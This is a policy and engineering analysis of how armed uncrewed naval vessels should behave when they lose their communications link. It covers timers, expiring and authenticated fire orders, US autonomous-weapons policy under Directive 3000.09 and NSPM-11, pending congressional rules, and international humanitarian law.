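| 60 s | Practically never | Practically never | Every 38 days |

At 40 per cent loss, the top of Filterwatch's range for Iran, a 3-second timer would falsely declare the link lost about twice a minute. A 60-second timer would rarely do so even at 80 per cent loss, but the ship in the earlier example had only 59 seconds to launch against a sea-skimming missile. Real losses come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than these estimates.

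Separate timers for weapons and steering reduce this conflict. The launcher could block firing unless a valid check message had arrived within the last 5 seconds, while the ship waited 10 minutes before changing course. A brief interruption would then pause the firing without sending the ship home.

The check messages need authentication and serial numbers. Without them, an enemy could send false or recorded messages, and a ship that had lost contact would keep waiting for orders. The messages also have to come from the right place, because a ship's terminal can stay connected to a satellite after the station ashore has lost power, and a computer in the station can keep sending check messages after the operator's screen has frozen. For weapons, the check should include some sign that a person is present, such as a button the operator presses every few minutes.

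The link needs checking in both directions. In American civil aviation, losing either the commands to an uncrewed aircraft or its reports counts as a lost link, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures*. If each check message includes the number of the last report the station received, the ship can tell whether its own transmissions are arriving. Otherwise, the ship could treat the link as working while its commander received nothing. If the ship is keeping radio silence, its commander can't tell whether it has sunk.

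The timer does not show why the link dropped. Strong noise in the ship's receiver suggests jamming, and a failed self-test suggests a broken antenna. But a jammer aimed at the satellite leaves the ship's receiver quiet, so the loss looks like a network outage. False navigation signals can make an antenna point slightly away from the satellite, which looks like a mechanical fault, and a failing amplifier can produce noise that looks like jamming. An incorrect encryption key makes every message unreadable even when the link is working. Staff ashore may know that the satellite provider has an outage, but they can't tell the ship.

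Letting the weapons' behaviour depend on the ship's diagnosis would therefore be risky. If the ship had more freedom to fire when it detected jamming, an enemy's jammer or a faulty amplifier could give it that freedom. Trying another link is more useful than guessing what is wrong with the first. The European Defence Agency recommends links of physically different kinds, such as UHF radio, satellite and underwater sound, so that a single cause is less likely to disable them all.

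### Where the ship goes

Aviation has detailed published procedures for lost links. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced procedures for air traffic controllers in *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) and later added them to its standing orders. Each aircraft's lost-link plan should contain at least a route, points to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery isn't feasible, according to *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. A controller who sees the lost-link code 7400 on the display looks up the plan and coordinates with others so that the aircraft can follow it, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*.

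These procedures work because other people know where the aircraft will go. Predictability also helps merchant ships keep clear of a USV, but an enemy who learns a warship's route home can wait along it. A navy, unlike a civil operator, therefore has a reason to vary the route and keep it secret.

The options for a vessel in the European Defence Agency's guide include continuing as before, stopping, dropping anchor, manoeuvring and going to an emergency position. In its example of an automatic shutdown, the vessel stops, drops anchor and switches off equipment. That may suit a survey boat in shallow water, but in the mid-Pacific the anchor won't reach the bottom, and a drifting ship is easy to board. The guide treats a vessel that has broken down as a danger to others and recommends day and night signals to show that it can't manoeuvre.

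A ship that keeps moving has to avoid collisions using its own sensors and software. Under the guide, the operator should answer when another vessel calls the USV by radio, but can't without a link. If strangers try to board, the ship can't report to the control station, so it can only manoeuvre away or broadcast a warning. Encrypting or erasing its data would at least limit what a captor learned.

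An armed ship that returns home when its link drops can endanger the port. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists a craft that loses communications and "returns armed" as an example of what can go wrong. It also recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. A crew could then meet the ship well away from a crowded port and check its weapons.

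A staged plan is probably best in most cases. The ship continues for a few minutes, then moves clear of traffic and loiters while it tries each link, and after some hours leaves for the rendezvous. But an enemy who could jam its links for that long could drive it out of the battle without hitting it, so a commander may prefer a longer wait for an important mission.

### What the weapons do

When the link drops, the ship can lock its weapons, hold them ready or continue under an earlier order. Locked weapons will not fire until a person unlocks them, over an authenticated link or by hand. Weapons held ready have power and a current track of the target but need a new order to fire. Under an earlier order, the ship may still carry out an attack that a person approved before the link dropped. None of these arrangements lets software choose a new target, which would be a much larger step.

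The table compares these choices with the choices for the ship's movement. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Choice | Collision | Capture | Wrongful attack | Mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship continues | Depends on traffic | Grows if the route nears the enemy | Depends on weapons | Low |
| Ship loiters | Low away from traffic | Grows with time | Depends on weapons | Moderate |
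| Ship returns | Grows near port | Low, unless the enemy knows the route | Low, but an accidental launch could endanger people in port | High |
| Ship stops | High in a shipping lane | High | Depends on weapons | High |
| Weapons locked | No direct effect | Captor can't easily fire them | Lowest | High |
| Weapons held ready | No direct effect | Captor may gain usable weapons | Low if the ship rejects false orders | Moderate |
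| Earlier order stands | No direct effect | Captor may gain usable weapons | Highest, and grows with the order's age | Lowest |

The main argument for locking the weapons is that a navy can often attack later if it misses a chance, but can't undo a missile strike on a ferry. The main argument against it is that any enemy with an adequate jammer could disarm the ship. If crewed ships nearby relied on its missiles for defence, people could die that way too. Holding the weapons ready is a reasonable compromise, because a 200-byte order can get through in a few seconds of restored contact. But it keeps the weapons powered for longer, and the U.S. Department of Defense recommends loading or energising them as late as possible.

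The same guide recommends that a craft enter a "predetermined safe (or acceptable risk) state" when it loses its link. It defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the situation, and gives the example that "weapons armed" is unsafe during transport but safe when engaging a target. A designer could therefore follow the guide and still leave a missile armed after the link dropped during an attack. For firing, the guide requires consent from a human or a "control entity", which may be software, together with criteria that an operator has set or verified. It doesn't specify how long those criteria remain valid without contact.

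### One approval, lost at four moments

In this invented example, a commander looks at a picture of an enemy frigate and sends order 417 at 14:00. The order allows the ship to launch one missile at the frigate on track 22, inside a circle with a 10 km radius around the frigate's 14:00 position, no later than 14:20. The frigate is 50 km from the ship, so a missile that averages 250 metres a second takes 200 seconds to reach it.

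If the link drops at 13:59, before the commander has approved the attack, the ship keeps tracking the frigate and holds its fire, however clear the target seems. The commander may not notice the loss and may still send an order to attack. If the network stores the order and delivers it at 14:12, it hasn't expired, but it is based on a picture more than 12 minutes old. A stricter design would reject any order that took longer than, say, two minutes to arrive. If the order arrives at 14:25, it has expired, and the ship must reject it under either design.

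The commander also can't tell whether the order arrived. The ship can acknowledge it, but the acknowledgement may get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no number of further acknowledgements over an unreliable link can guarantee that both sides agree on what to do. An expiry time removes the worst of the uncertainty, because after 14:20 the commander knows the ship will not launch under order 417, whether or not it received the order.

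The decision is harder if the link drops at 14:03, after the order arrives but before launch, because the ship has a valid approval but can't receive a cancellation. A cautious design suspends the approval as soon as the link drops, while a permissive one lets the ship fire until 14:20, provided it has tracked the frigate without a break and the frigate is still inside the circle. The commander should make this choice in the order, because she knows more than the designer about the surroundings. She might let the approval stand for a frigate alone in open sea, but not for one near a ferry route. At 15 metres a second, the frigate could leave the circle in about 11 minutes. Once it leaves, the approval should lapse for good, even if the frigate comes back.

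The unbroken track matters because the area the frigate could be in grows quickly once the ship loses sight of it. After a time t, a frigate with speed v could be anywhere in a circle of area πv²t². At 15 metres a second, that is 64 square kilometres after 5 minutes and 1,018 after 20. If there is one other vessel per 100 square kilometres, the ship usually has to distinguish the frigate from at most one other vessel after 5 minutes, but from about ten after 20.

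The order must also specify whether the expiry time applies to launch or impact. Under order 417 the ship could launch at 14:19, and the missile would arrive after 14:22. If friendly ships were due to enter the area at 14:20, the last acceptable launch would be at 14:16:40.

Suppose instead that the ship launches at 14:10 and the link drops at 14:11, when the missile is 35 km from the frigate. The expiry time no longer matters, because the missile will arrive at about 14:13. If the missile has no data link of its own, nobody could have recalled it anyway. If it has one, the ship may still be in contact with it, but nobody is aboard to decide whether to abort.

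The missile's designers have to choose what it does when it receives no signal from a person. If it flies on unless it receives an abort order, nobody can recall it under jamming, but if it aborts unless it receives a confirmation, an enemy can easily defeat it by jamming. A fast missile can't circle while it waits for contact. A loitering munition, like those in the Digital Talon exercise, could do so and then ditch in empty water when its fuel or battery ran low.

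Order 417 allowed one launch, so if the link drops at 14:14, after the first missile arrives, the ship can't fire again even though the order has six minutes left to run. An order to fire until the frigate was destroyed would leave the software to judge the damage and whether the crew had surrendered, which also has legal consequences. A commander who expected to lose contact could approve two missiles in advance, the second to be fired only if the first missed, but the ship would need a reliable way to detect a miss.

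The ship also has to record each launch in memory that survives a restart. Otherwise, if its computer restarted at 14:15, it could find an unexpired order for one missile and carry it out again.

### Late and replayed orders

The ship is most likely to receive old orders when the link comes back, because the network may deliver everything it has stored. Suppose the commander cancels order 417 at 14:06 with message 418, and both messages reach the ship at 14:10, the order half a second before the cancellation. A ship that acts on each message as it arrives could launch before it processes the cancellation. The ship should instead collect the waiting messages first, sort them by number and follow the latest. If message 418 arrives first, the ship should reject 417 because its number is lower. The same check blocks an order the ship has already accepted if an enemy records and replays it.

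The U.S. Department of Defense recommends that a craft recognise an invalid command, refuse it, report it and revert to a predefined action, which can be to do nothing. The ship cannot send the report until the link returns. It should keep a record of rejected orders, because a series of them may be the first evidence that an enemy has been imitating its commander.

An expiry time works best as a time of day. If the order allowed "20 minutes from receipt", a message that arrived an hour late would still give the ship the full 20 minutes. Spoofed satellite navigation could give the ship the wrong time, but the ship can check satellite time against its own clock and treat a sudden jump of several minutes as suspect. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in 30 days.

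The ship can also check that an order is new without using a clock. It sends a random number with its request to fire, and the commander's order has to include the same number. A recording of an older order contains the wrong number, so the ship rejects it. However, this method requires the ship to transmit, which can reveal its position. An expiry time is still necessary because a genuine order could arrive late.

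To prevent accidental firing, the guide recommends separate arm and fire messages, each from a distinct action by the controller, with the weapon's identifier and in the correct order. It adds that "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform", where UxS means any uncrewed system. The wording allows two readings. It could mean that neither message may come from the ship, which would rule out any launch after the link is lost unless both messages had already arrived. It could also mean only that the two may not both come from the ship, so a commander could send the arm message before the loss and software aboard could send the fire message afterwards. The second reading leaves much more room for an attack without contact.

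After contact returns, the commander should find out what the ship has done before sending new orders. The guide recommends treating a craft as unsafe until someone or something has verified its state, including after a loss of communication. The European Defence Agency warns of a related problem it calls control resonance, in which an operator, because of a delay, sends another command before seeing the effect of the last one. In the example, a commander who didn't know that the first missile had launched might approve another with a new number. The ship would accept that order as genuine and fire a second missile at a target that needed only one.

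### What the published standards leave open

The Navy's common software standard for uncrewed vessels is the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA). *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview* (Wilhelm, 2023) describes it as a set of interfaces, which are agreed formats that programs aboard a vessel use to exchange information and commands. Its groups of services include communications, manoeuvring, and "sensor and effector management", where an effector can be a weapon. UMAA covers medium and large USVs, among other vessels (Defense Standardization Program, 2020).

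UMAA could make lost-link behaviour easier to build, because the software that detects a loss could use the same commands on different vessels. The example services in Wilhelm's presentation include station-keeping, drifting, anchoring and following a racetrack pattern, all of which a ship might do while waiting for contact. The examples also include cameras but no weapons. This is weak evidence of what the real system covers, because the list is not complete and the public version of UMAA lags behind the restricted one.

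An agreed format also doesn't determine how the ship behaves. UMAA supplies no operational software and covers only the vessel. The operator's controls belong to a separate project, the Common Control System, which the Navy wants to install in shore control centres and in the combat systems of crewed ships, according to *PMS 406 Unmanned Maritime Systems* (Small, 2022). An approval with an expiry time depends on both projects, because the operator's equipment has to include the time in the order and the ship has to enforce it.

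Two NATO standards address similar issues for allied forces. STANAG 4586 sets interfaces for controlling uncrewed aircraft, and its NATO scope statement includes weapons among the payloads that operators can control over the data link. According to Janes, STANAG 4817 aims to let uncrewed systems of every kind work together, from high-level headquarters down to individual control stations. Such standards could help one navy's destroyer take over another navy's USV after the original operator lost contact. Whether the destroyer could also take over a pending approval to attack is a separate question, and the safest rule would require the new commander to approve the attack again.

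The rules for weapons are not public. The Navy has not disclosed whether a pending approval on one of its armed USVs survives a lost link, how long the ship's timers run, or what its missiles do if they lose contact in flight. The European guide marks several entries "governmental use only", and some of those may cover weapons. Navies have good reason to keep such details secret, because an enemy who knew the length of a timer would know how long to keep jamming. Outsiders can judge whether a proposed rule makes sense, but they cannot check whether any armed ship at sea follows it.

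## What does American policy say about an armed vessel that has lost contact?

The Navy keeps its ships' lost-link settings secret, but the policy on how designers may build such weapons is public. From 2012 to 2023, that policy barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The latest public version omits this rule, so its general rules on autonomous modes, engagement limits and failures apply instead. These leave more to the judgement of designers and senior officials.

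### The sentence in the 2012 directive

The Department of Defense issued the original Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Paragraph 4.c.(1) covered semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was aboard an uncrewed platform or integrated with one, designers had to ensure that, after "degraded or lost communications", it would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

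The sentence did not require a ship to lock its weapons when the link dropped. Order 417, the invented example in which a commander approves an attack on a frigate just before losing contact, would have complied because an operator had selected the frigate. The sentence also set no limit on how old a selection could be, so a ship could have attacked a target on Thursday that its operator had selected on Monday.

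Paragraph 4.d allowed exceptions to this sentence. A weapon that didn't meet the conditions could still go ahead if the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before fielding. The sentence mainly closed a loophole. Without it, a programme might have avoided this senior review by describing a weapon as semi-autonomous because an operator normally chose the targets, even though the weapon would choose them by itself once its link failed.

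The sentence remained in force for just over ten years. When the Department of Defense amended the directive in May 2017, it described the changes as administrative and did not alter the sentence.

### What the 2023 text does instead

In January 2023 the Department of Defense replaced the directive. The new version omits the old sentence without explanation, and the corresponding paragraph, 1.2.d.(1), doesn't mention communications. The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant, since a weapon meant to pick new targets after losing contact already doesn't fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

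The new paragraph explicitly exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a launcher on an uncrewed ship needs an operator to select each target while the link works, but selects its own targets after an hour without contact. The launcher has an autonomous mode even if the ship never loses its link, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption covers it.

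This test is broader than the 2012 sentence because it covers any autonomous mode, whatever triggers it, and also applies to crewed ships. Its weak point is the word "intended". A launcher with software that could select targets can still count as semi-autonomous if its owners don't intend to use the software that way. The directive partly addresses this by forbidding the commanders of American forces in each region to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander whose links fail in wartime would therefore need that approval before switching on the dormant software.

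Another rule requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, but it more firmly required these measures to "ensure" the result.

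A ship with no link can't obtain more input, so in the example it would have to end the attack if the frigate left the 10 km circle or the order expired at 14:20. But losing contact doesn't trigger this rule by itself. If a commander selected a particular flotilla and allowed three days and a large stretch of ocean for the attack, the ship could stay within its limits for three days without hearing from anyone.

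The 2023 text comes closest to discussing a lost link in its glossary, which, like the 2012 glossary, lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of "failure". The 2023 version adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A designer could reasonably cite this passage to support a ship that keeps fighting after jamming cuts it off. The directive doesn't quantify an acceptable level of risk.

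Weapons that use AI must also meet the department's "governable" principle, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A remote off switch doesn't work without a link, so an uncrewed ship would need an automatic cut-off to meet this principle while out of contact, though the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

The testing rules may do more in practice than any of these general requirements. Tests must be realistic and include an adversary's "realistic and practicable countermeasures", such as jamming. A ship's lost-link mode would probably be what the directive calls an operating state. If designers change the conditions for entering that state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may require a new test of the whole system. That is a good safeguard if the director has enough staff to use it, but the Pentagon's latest budget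 request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Weapons that defend uncrewed vessels

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) of the 2023 directive also exempts from senior review operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against "materiel targets". The 2012 exemption for supervised weapons covered only the defence of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. Under the 2012 text, a gun that shot down missiles by itself could avoid senior review on a destroyer but not on a USV.

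The change has a practical justification, because a person may not be able to approve a shot at a sea-skimming missile in time, even over a good link. But the new exemption is looser for uncrewed vessels than for crewed ones. A weapon that protects a crewed ship has to be for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences. Neither condition appears in the paragraph on uncrewed vessels or in the matching question in the directive's flow chart. This is odd, because the argument for automatic fire is stronger when it would save a crew than when it would save only a USV, whose loss would cost money and perhaps expose secrets.

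The word "defending" is therefore the main limit, and its scope isn't clear. It plainly covers shooting down an incoming missile and probably covers firing at an uncrewed boat about to ram the ship. Sinking a distant vessel because it might attack tomorrow would be hard to call defending, although the paragraph sets no limit on distance or time.

"Materiel" is also hard to interpret. It ordinarily means equipment, so the exemption doesn't cover a weapon that selects people as targets. But the directive doesn't specify how to treat equipment with a crew aboard, such as a fast attack boat. A USV in the Gulf might meet such boats more often than missiles, which have nobody aboard.

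If a USV's missiles protect a nearby carrier, the exemption for crewed ships applies instead. Since 2023 it has included "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be on a different vessel from the one it protects. This suits the Navy's idea of using large USVs as extra magazines. The exemptions depend on intended use, so an SM-6 system that automatically intercepts missiles could avoid senior review, but it would need that review if it also found and attacked ships by itself.

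The table applies the two versions to a ship that has lost contact.

| What the ship does without asking | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a frigate that an operator selected earlier, within the commander's limits | No senior review | No senior review |
| Attacks any missile boat it finds in a set area | Senior review | Senior review |
| Shoots down a missile aimed at itself | Senior review | No senior review, if the weapon still counts as operator-supervised |
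| Shoots down a missile aimed at a crewed ship nearby | Senior review | No senior review, if the weapon still counts as operator-supervised and the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
| Jams an enemy radar that it selected itself | No senior review | No senior review |

Both versions of the directive exempt non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which covers the jamming case. The directive doesn't apply to mines, even one that explodes long after the USV that laid it has lost contact.

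An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still has to allow appropriate human judgement, pass its tests and a legal review, and stay within the limits on each engagement. The Pentagon's acquisition rules should also require a programme to document why its weapon qualifies for the exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish that document.

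### Is the weapon still supervised if nobody can reach it?

Two entries in the table depend on whether the weapon "still counts as operator-supervised". When a jammer cuts the link, operators can no longer intervene to end an engagement, and the directive doesn't directly address whether that changes the weapon's category.

On one reading, losing contact doesn't change a weapon's category. The definition concerns how a weapon "is designed", and this one has working controls that its operators temporarily can't reach. Officials also have to classify a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, when nobody knows which links will fail. If the category changed whenever a link dropped, a weapon could need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during a battle, then no longer need it once the link returned.

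Under the other reading, a weapon designed to keep selecting and attacking targets while nobody can stop it is not operator-supervised in that mode. The best evidence for this is in the directive's definitions, which require that operators be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure" and list jamming and communications degradation as causes of failure. This suggests that operators must still be able to intervene during jamming. On a destroyer they can, because a sailor can switch the gun off by hand.

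Under this stricter reading, the exemption for uncrewed vessels would still cover a weapon that stopped selecting targets when its heartbeat timer ran out, since it would never fight unsupervised. Such an exemption would be useful when the link works and an operator is watching but has too little time to approve each shot. This answers the objection that the exemption would cover almost nothing because no design can guarantee access to a ship during a complete loss of contact.

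A designer might let the ship fire in limited cases after losing contact, because the definition requires only that operators can intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The ship could fire at most two interceptors, and only at fast, low objects heading straight for it. It would then have to wait for a person. This would limit the harm, though a low-flying aircraft could meet the same criteria. It would fit the definition's purpose better than its wording, since operators still couldn't intervene.

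The stricter reading fits the text better when a navy plans for the weapon to keep fighting without a link. The exemption depends on how a weapon is "intended to be used", and if the navy instructs the ship to keep firing under jamming, unsupervised fire is an intended use that senior officials should review. The design-based reading makes more sense for an unplanned dropout of a few seconds. Outsiders can't tell which reading the Pentagon follows, because it has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

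### The directive does not always require a person in the loop

Neither reading would forbid the weapon from firing. Under the stricter one, the weapon would only have to go to senior officials, who could approve it. American policy does not always require a person in the loop, although it is commonly believed to.

Official statements add to the confusion. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reported. That claim covers only current practice, which officials could change without breaching the directive. The April 2026 targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

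The human judgement that the directive requires can come long before the shot. Under the 2023 text, officials who review a weapon before development check that its design allows for human judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". The 2012 criterion didn't mention planning. A commander who chooses the weapon, area, targets and time limit before the ship sails could therefore meet the requirement, even if the ship has lost contact by the time it fires.

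That doesn't permit a vessel to fire whenever the link drops. Before formal development, the reviewers also have to verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets, and that the weapon will end engagements it can't complete within its limits. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. A modified version needs a new review if its targets, its environment or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those for the approved version. For example, if the Navy adapted an approved USV weapon for much heavier jamming, it might need new approval.

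### The urgent-need waiver

Any one of four top officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. A navy losing USVs because jamming kept them from firing could probably make a plausible case for a waiver.

The 2012 directive also allowed a waiver, but not of the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception. This probably isn't a serious loosening, because a separate paragraph requires the military services to obtain legal reviews of these weapons, and the waiver doesn't apply to it. The services would still have to obtain a review even if a waiver removed the legal check from the senior officials' list.

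The waiver also leaves the basic design policy in place. A USV weapon fielded in a hurry would still have to allow appropriate human judgement, undergo rigorous testing, and end an engagement that it couldn't complete within its commander's limits.

Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, unofficial copy in AGORA, a collection of AI laws). The notice must describe the weapon, explain the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

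Reporting waivers to Congress is useful for oversight but too slow to stop a weapon's first use, because a USV could fire under a waiver weeks before Congress heard of it. The reporting duty also covers waivers under "any successor directive", so rewriting the policy wouldn't end it. But if a new directive abolished the senior review, the Pentagon would have no waivers to report.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

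The White House memorandum NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by 4 December.

That is weak evidence that the 2023 text is still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did in April with its unclassified targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, and rules for weapons that lose contact would fit there.

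The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but some of its definitions would affect a revision. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also requires them to be "robust", meaning that they maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. These requirements conflict when an armed ship loses its link, because it can maintain its performance only by fighting while nobody can monitor or correct it. The memorandum doesn't state which requirement should take priority.

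Another passage could push designers towards ships that need no link. It calls for contracts or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The most obvious target is a software supplier that withdraws its product. The passage doesn't mention satellite services, but it could be read to cover them, because a satellite company that cuts off a USV could have much the same effect.

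A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which DefenseScoop obtained, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy could trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. An uncrewed ship out of contact would be especially vulnerable, since an enemy might feed it a false position or show it a decoy while nobody was watching. Without a published text of the revision, nobody outside the government can say whether Gallego's warning was justified.

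### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. The draft covers autonomous weapons and military AI, and would put more of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it largely endorses these weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft would write the existing senior review into law, making it harder for the Pentagon to abolish it by revising its own directive. It would also require weapons to allow human operators to supervise them, to include a way to intervene or terminate, and to have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". The weapons would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

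These provisions sound stricter than the directive, but they could leave the same uncertainty about a ship that nobody can reach. If an operator must be able to intervene at every moment, the ship has to stop attacking when its link fails. If the ship only needs to have such controls when it leaves port, it may continue attacking. "Manual control" is even harder to apply to a vessel with no one aboard. The most sensible interpretation is probably that the ship should hold its fire until a person takes over again, but a contractor could argue that a remote-control mode on a second radio is enough.

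If a ship fired while it was out of contact, the proposed records of target selection could show why, provided that the ship survived or had sent the data. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Designers of other ships could then learn from incidents such as a USV almost attacking a ferry during a dropout.

None of this is law. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a motion to open debate failed in the full Senate by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The dispute was over the war with Iran, not the autonomous weapons rules. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the war, and that most House Democrats voted against the House version for the same reason. That version passed on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

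*Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. It mentions disagreements over issues including a proposed command for robotic systems and limits on contractors' share buybacks, but not over the rules on autonomous weapons. The list is partial, so the negotiators may have accepted those rules, dropped them or not reached them yet. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the authorisation act and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding for the Pentagon runs out on 11 December.

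Both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass a final act before 3 January 2027. The proposals on autonomous weapons could well return, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the committee took most of its language from, is in line to chair the committee.

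## What does international law require of an armed vessel out of contact?

No treaty appears to have a rule specifically for an armed uncrewed ship that has lost its link. The ship is still subject to international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that this law already covers autonomous weapons. Governments have not yet agreed on specific limits for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

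Humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. If an uncrewed vessel sinks the wrong ship while out of contact, the legal question is therefore what its commander, designers and navy did before the link dropped.

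### Hague Convention VIII

The closest treaty rule is in the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, usually called Hague Convention VIII. Governments signed it in October 1907, the United States ratified it in 1909, and it entered into force in January 1910.

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. Article 1, as published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless their design makes them harmless within an hour of whoever laid them losing control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss.

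To meet the one-hour limit, a mine needs a mechanism that works without any outside message, such as a clock or a plug that dissolves in seawater and floods the mine. The countdown starts when control is lost. A heartbeat timer on a USV works on the same principle, locking the launcher when signals stop arriving.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 would apply to unanchored contact mines that a USV laid and to torpedoes that it fired, but not to its missiles or guns or to the USV itself. According to the abstract of *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, the convention effectively excludes even modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. The article adds that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines, the practices that states follow because they consider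 them binding. Those practices are a weak basis for a rule about ships armed with missiles.

The convention is more useful as an analogy, but not all of it supports disarming the ship. Article 1 sets no time limit for an anchored mine, which may stay live with nobody controlling it for as long as its mooring holds. The governments of 1907 therefore accepted some weapons that could sink a ship without anyone deciding to sink it at that moment, provided the weapons stayed where somebody had put them. Order 417, the invented order to fire one missile at a frigate, has a similar restriction, because the frigate must stay inside a circle with a 10 km radius.

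A one-hour limit copied from the 1907 mine rule would also leave a USV dangerous over a much larger area than a mine. After an hour, a mine drifting at 1 knot could be anywhere within about 11 square kilometres, while a USV moving at 20 knots could be anywhere within about 4,300. That area is 400 times as large, before counting the range of the USV's missiles. However, a USV has sensors that may distinguish a ferry from a frigate, whereas a contact mine explodes against either. The case for copying the mine rule therefore weakens as those sensors improve.

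The torpedo rule fits one-way attack boats better. If one of the Corsairs at Bandar Abbas had missed the pier and drifted away with live explosives, it would have endangered passing ships much as a stray torpedo does. Lawyers could argue over whether such a boat legally counts as a torpedo, but a mechanism that disarms it after a miss would be sensible either way.

### The duty to cancel an attack

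Three rules of humanitarian law matter most for a ship out of contact. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to protect civilians before and during an attack.

According to Brehm (2019) in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British advocacy organisation Article 36, attackers must, as a precaution, do "everything feasible" to verify that the law doesn't protect their targets. They must also be able to assess the expected civilian harm, and to suspend or cancel the attack to prevent disproportionate harm.

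In the 2026 United Nations talks, the United Kingdom cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as the treaty source of the duty. Turkey and the United States are not parties to that protocol, so any such duty on their ships has to come from customary law or other treaties. States can dispute the exact content of customary law more easily than the text of a treaty.

A commander who has lost her link to the ship can't cancel an attack, and she could argue that the law requires only what is feasible. That is a good argument in the first minutes of an unexpected dropout, but it is much weaker if she expected jamming when she gave the order, because she could have set a shorter time limit or told the ship to suspend the approval if contact failed. Accepting the argument in every case would also let a navy avoid the duty to cancel by using less reliable radios.

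The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doesn't read the law as requiring a permanent link. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its representative said that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this view, a USV could lawfully fire while out of contact if its commander had restricted the target, area and time tightly enough to know roughly what would happen.

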